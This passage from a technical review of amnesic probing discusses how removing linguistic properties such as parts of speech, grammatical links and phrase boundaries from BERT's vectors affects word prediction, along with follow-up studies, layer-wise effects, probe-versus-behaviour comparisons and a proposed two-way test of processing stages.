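The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy on the intact 768-dimensional vectors was about 94 per cent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) |
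|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entities | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical links, parts of speech and entities matter for word prediction. Phrase boundaries do not seem to matter at the top of the model, although a linear probe predicts them with about 84 per cent accuracy. The evidence on grammatical links is weak, because removing 738 random directions harms word prediction almost as much as removing the directions that encode those links.

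When the word was masked, BERT predicted it correctly from the intact vectors 57 per cent of the time. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy to 33 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55 per cent. Accuracy fell most for words such as "the" and "and", dropping from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners and from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions. On nouns it fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. After the part-of-speech information was removed, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" in some sentences.

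The rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was close to zero (0.085 in size, with a p-value of 0.87). *Amnesic Probing* presents this as evidence that good probe scores do not indicate use. But with only six properties, the approximate 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the correlation could be strong in either direction. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe could read them and yet removing them did no harm.

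### How much of the damage came from the method

Removing 738 of 768 dimensions leaves little of the vector. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared the original method with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE is stricter and guarantees mathematically that no linear probe can recover the property.

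The table gives word-prediction accuracy when BERT could see the word. The figures in brackets are for equally many random directions.

| Property | Original method (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

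In this re-run, the original method did less damage than random directions on two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT used those two. The newer methods removed only 12 to 45 directions and gave clear evidence that BERT used all three. But the effects were much smaller than the original ones. Removing the grammatical links caused a drop of 7 to 15 points instead of 87, and detailed parts of speech now mattered more than the links. A researcher who wants to rank properties by importance therefore needs to try more than one removal method.

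Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest entities or phrase boundaries because the original data were not available. They report single runs but say repeated runs gave similar results.

### Damage at each layer

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers as usual and measured how well BERT predicted words. When BERT could see the word, removing broad parts of speech lowered accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points. Removing entities also lowered it most at layer 11, by 31 points. The pipeline account, by contrast, places parts of speech early, and probes could read them with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer.

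When the word was masked, removing parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, removing entities at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. But probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so a plot of probe accuracy by layer for the masked words would have placed parts of speech late, despite the damage from removing them around layer 3.

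A simpler explanation for the peak at layer 11 may be that later layers can rebuild what a researcher removes. When BERT's input included the word, removing part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in later layers by 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was removed from a higher layer. Layer 11 has just one layer above it to rebuild the information, so it could look most important even if every layer used that information equally.

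Repair cannot explain the peak around layer 3 for masked words as easily. After removal at layer 2, probes on the later layers reached only 33 to 42 per cent accuracy, little better than always guessing the most common tag (32 per cent). The later layers apparently depended on information from layer 2 to encode a masked word's part of speech. But all these layer results come from the original removal method, so they need repeating with a more precise one.

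### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour in 32 models

Another approach is to compare probe scores with what models do. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* for 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe to recover the grammatical links in a sentence, and used each model's best layer. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of similar sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "The guards open the gate" and "The guards opens the gate". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

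None of the three probes significantly predicted which models did better on the whole benchmark. The best predictor explained about 5 per cent of the differences between models, after the usual adjustment (*p* = 0.12). Scores on only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words such as "himself", were significantly related to probe results, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result, because a control probe trained on word similarity, not syntax, significantly predicted scores on irregular word forms.

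For subject–verb agreement, they also checked sentence by sentence whether the probe had found the link between the subject and the verb, and whether the model had preferred the right sentence. In three of four difficult sets of sentences, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, compared with 50 per cent for two separate coin tosses.

They conclude that probe accuracy does not predict grammatical performance at all, but their data don't support a claim that strong. The best result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relation is still possible. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests because many of the 32 models belong to the same families.

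The comparison also can't show whether any one model uses syntax. All 32 models might depend on the grammatical links that the probes find, and their BLiMP scores might differ for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so they can't rule this out.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* reports an even larger gap between probes and behaviour. Probes on Llama 3 models scored 0.93 out of 1 at finding lines of a sermon with parallel wording, while the models scored 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly. But the distance between lines alone scored 0.98, so the probes may have detected position instead of parallelism.

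### What a removal can miss

Removal experiments can wrongly suggest that a model uses a property, because the probe's directions may also carry other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even in a set-up designed to favour the right features, the trained probe gave some weight to other features. Projecting out the probe's directions would then remove part of those other features too.

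Removal methods can also miss a property that the model uses. All the methods described so far are linear, so the model may still have the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a related problem with redundant information. Suppose a vector stores the subject's number in two places, and the probe learns to read one while the model uses the other. An edit guided by that probe would not change the output, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model ignores number. Repeated removal reduces this risk, but only for copies that a linear probe can find.

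A stronger, non-linear intervention may remove more of the property but also do more collateral damage, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. The best choice may also depend on the layer. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found in its tests that linear interventions were more reliable in later layers and non-linear ones in early and middle layers. A study that uses one linear method throughout could therefore underestimate how much the early layers matter, which is a serious weakness when the claim is about stages.

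A null result also applies only to the property and layer tested. Removing phrase boundaries at the top of BERT did no harm, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them earlier, and the results for masked words support this. Even if BERT never used phrase boundaries, it could still compute coreference from parts of speech. None of these results would refute an order claim.

### A two-way test of stages

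Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's representations and measures the damage to word prediction, but a claim that the model works in stages requires measuring the damage to another property. If BERT computes coreference from parts of speech, removing parts of speech should harm coreference in higher layers far more than removing coreference harms parts of speech. Testing both removals is necessary because, if two properties merely share directions in the vectors, removing either one will damage the other.

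A researcher could run the test as follows:

1. Choose a layer where probes can read both properties clearly above the baselines. If coreference were not yet readable there, removing it would change nothing, and the expected asymmetry would appear automatically.
2. Remove parts of speech at that layer, and check that a new probe can no longer read them.
3. Probe for coreference at the same layer before running the rest of the model. An immediate drop means that the removal took coreference information with it.
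4. Run the remaining layers and train new coreference probes on them. A probe trained on the intact model might fail only because the vectors have moved. If later layers rebuild parts of speech, remove them again at each layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the properties exchanged.
6. Repeat both directions with random removals that change the vectors by the same amount.

The raw losses are not comparable, because the two tasks have different baselines. One solution is to divide the extra loss by the margin that was available to lose:

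relative damage = (score after random removal − score after removing the property) / (score after random removal − baseline)

The table shows invented results that would support the stage claim, provided coreference did not drop immediately in step 3.

| Removed at layer 4 | Probed at layer 9 | Baseline | After random removal | After removing the property | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
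| Parts of speech | Coreference | 60 | 88 | 74 | 14/28 = 50% |
| Coreference | Parts of speech | 30 | 95 | 92 | 3/65 = 5% |

Large damage in both directions would suggest that the properties share information, or that each helps to compute the other. Little damage in either direction could mean that the properties are independent, or that the removal was incomplete.

In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) give an example of shared information. They removed six properties from BERT's vectors one at a time and probed for the others at the same layer. Removing subject number lowered accuracy on object number from about 94 to 71 per cent, and removing object number did the same to subject number. Removing any of the other four properties left both at 86 to 87 per cent. The two number labels were highly correlated in the story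 they used. Someone who had removed only subject number and probed only for object number might have mistaken this overlap for a stage of processing.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* found that edits that replace one value of a property with another were more reliable than edits that remove the property. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) changes the property in the sentence itself, for example by making a singular noun plural. Such an edit affects every layer, so to test a particular layer, a researcher would have to copy that layer's vectors from the edited sentence into a run on the original.

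A claim about levels again needs several properties from each level. With three syntactic and three semantic properties, removing each property once at a layer covers all nine syntactic-semantic pairs in both directions, because all the other properties can be probed after each removal. The results for the nine pairs are not independent, however, because each property appears in three of them.
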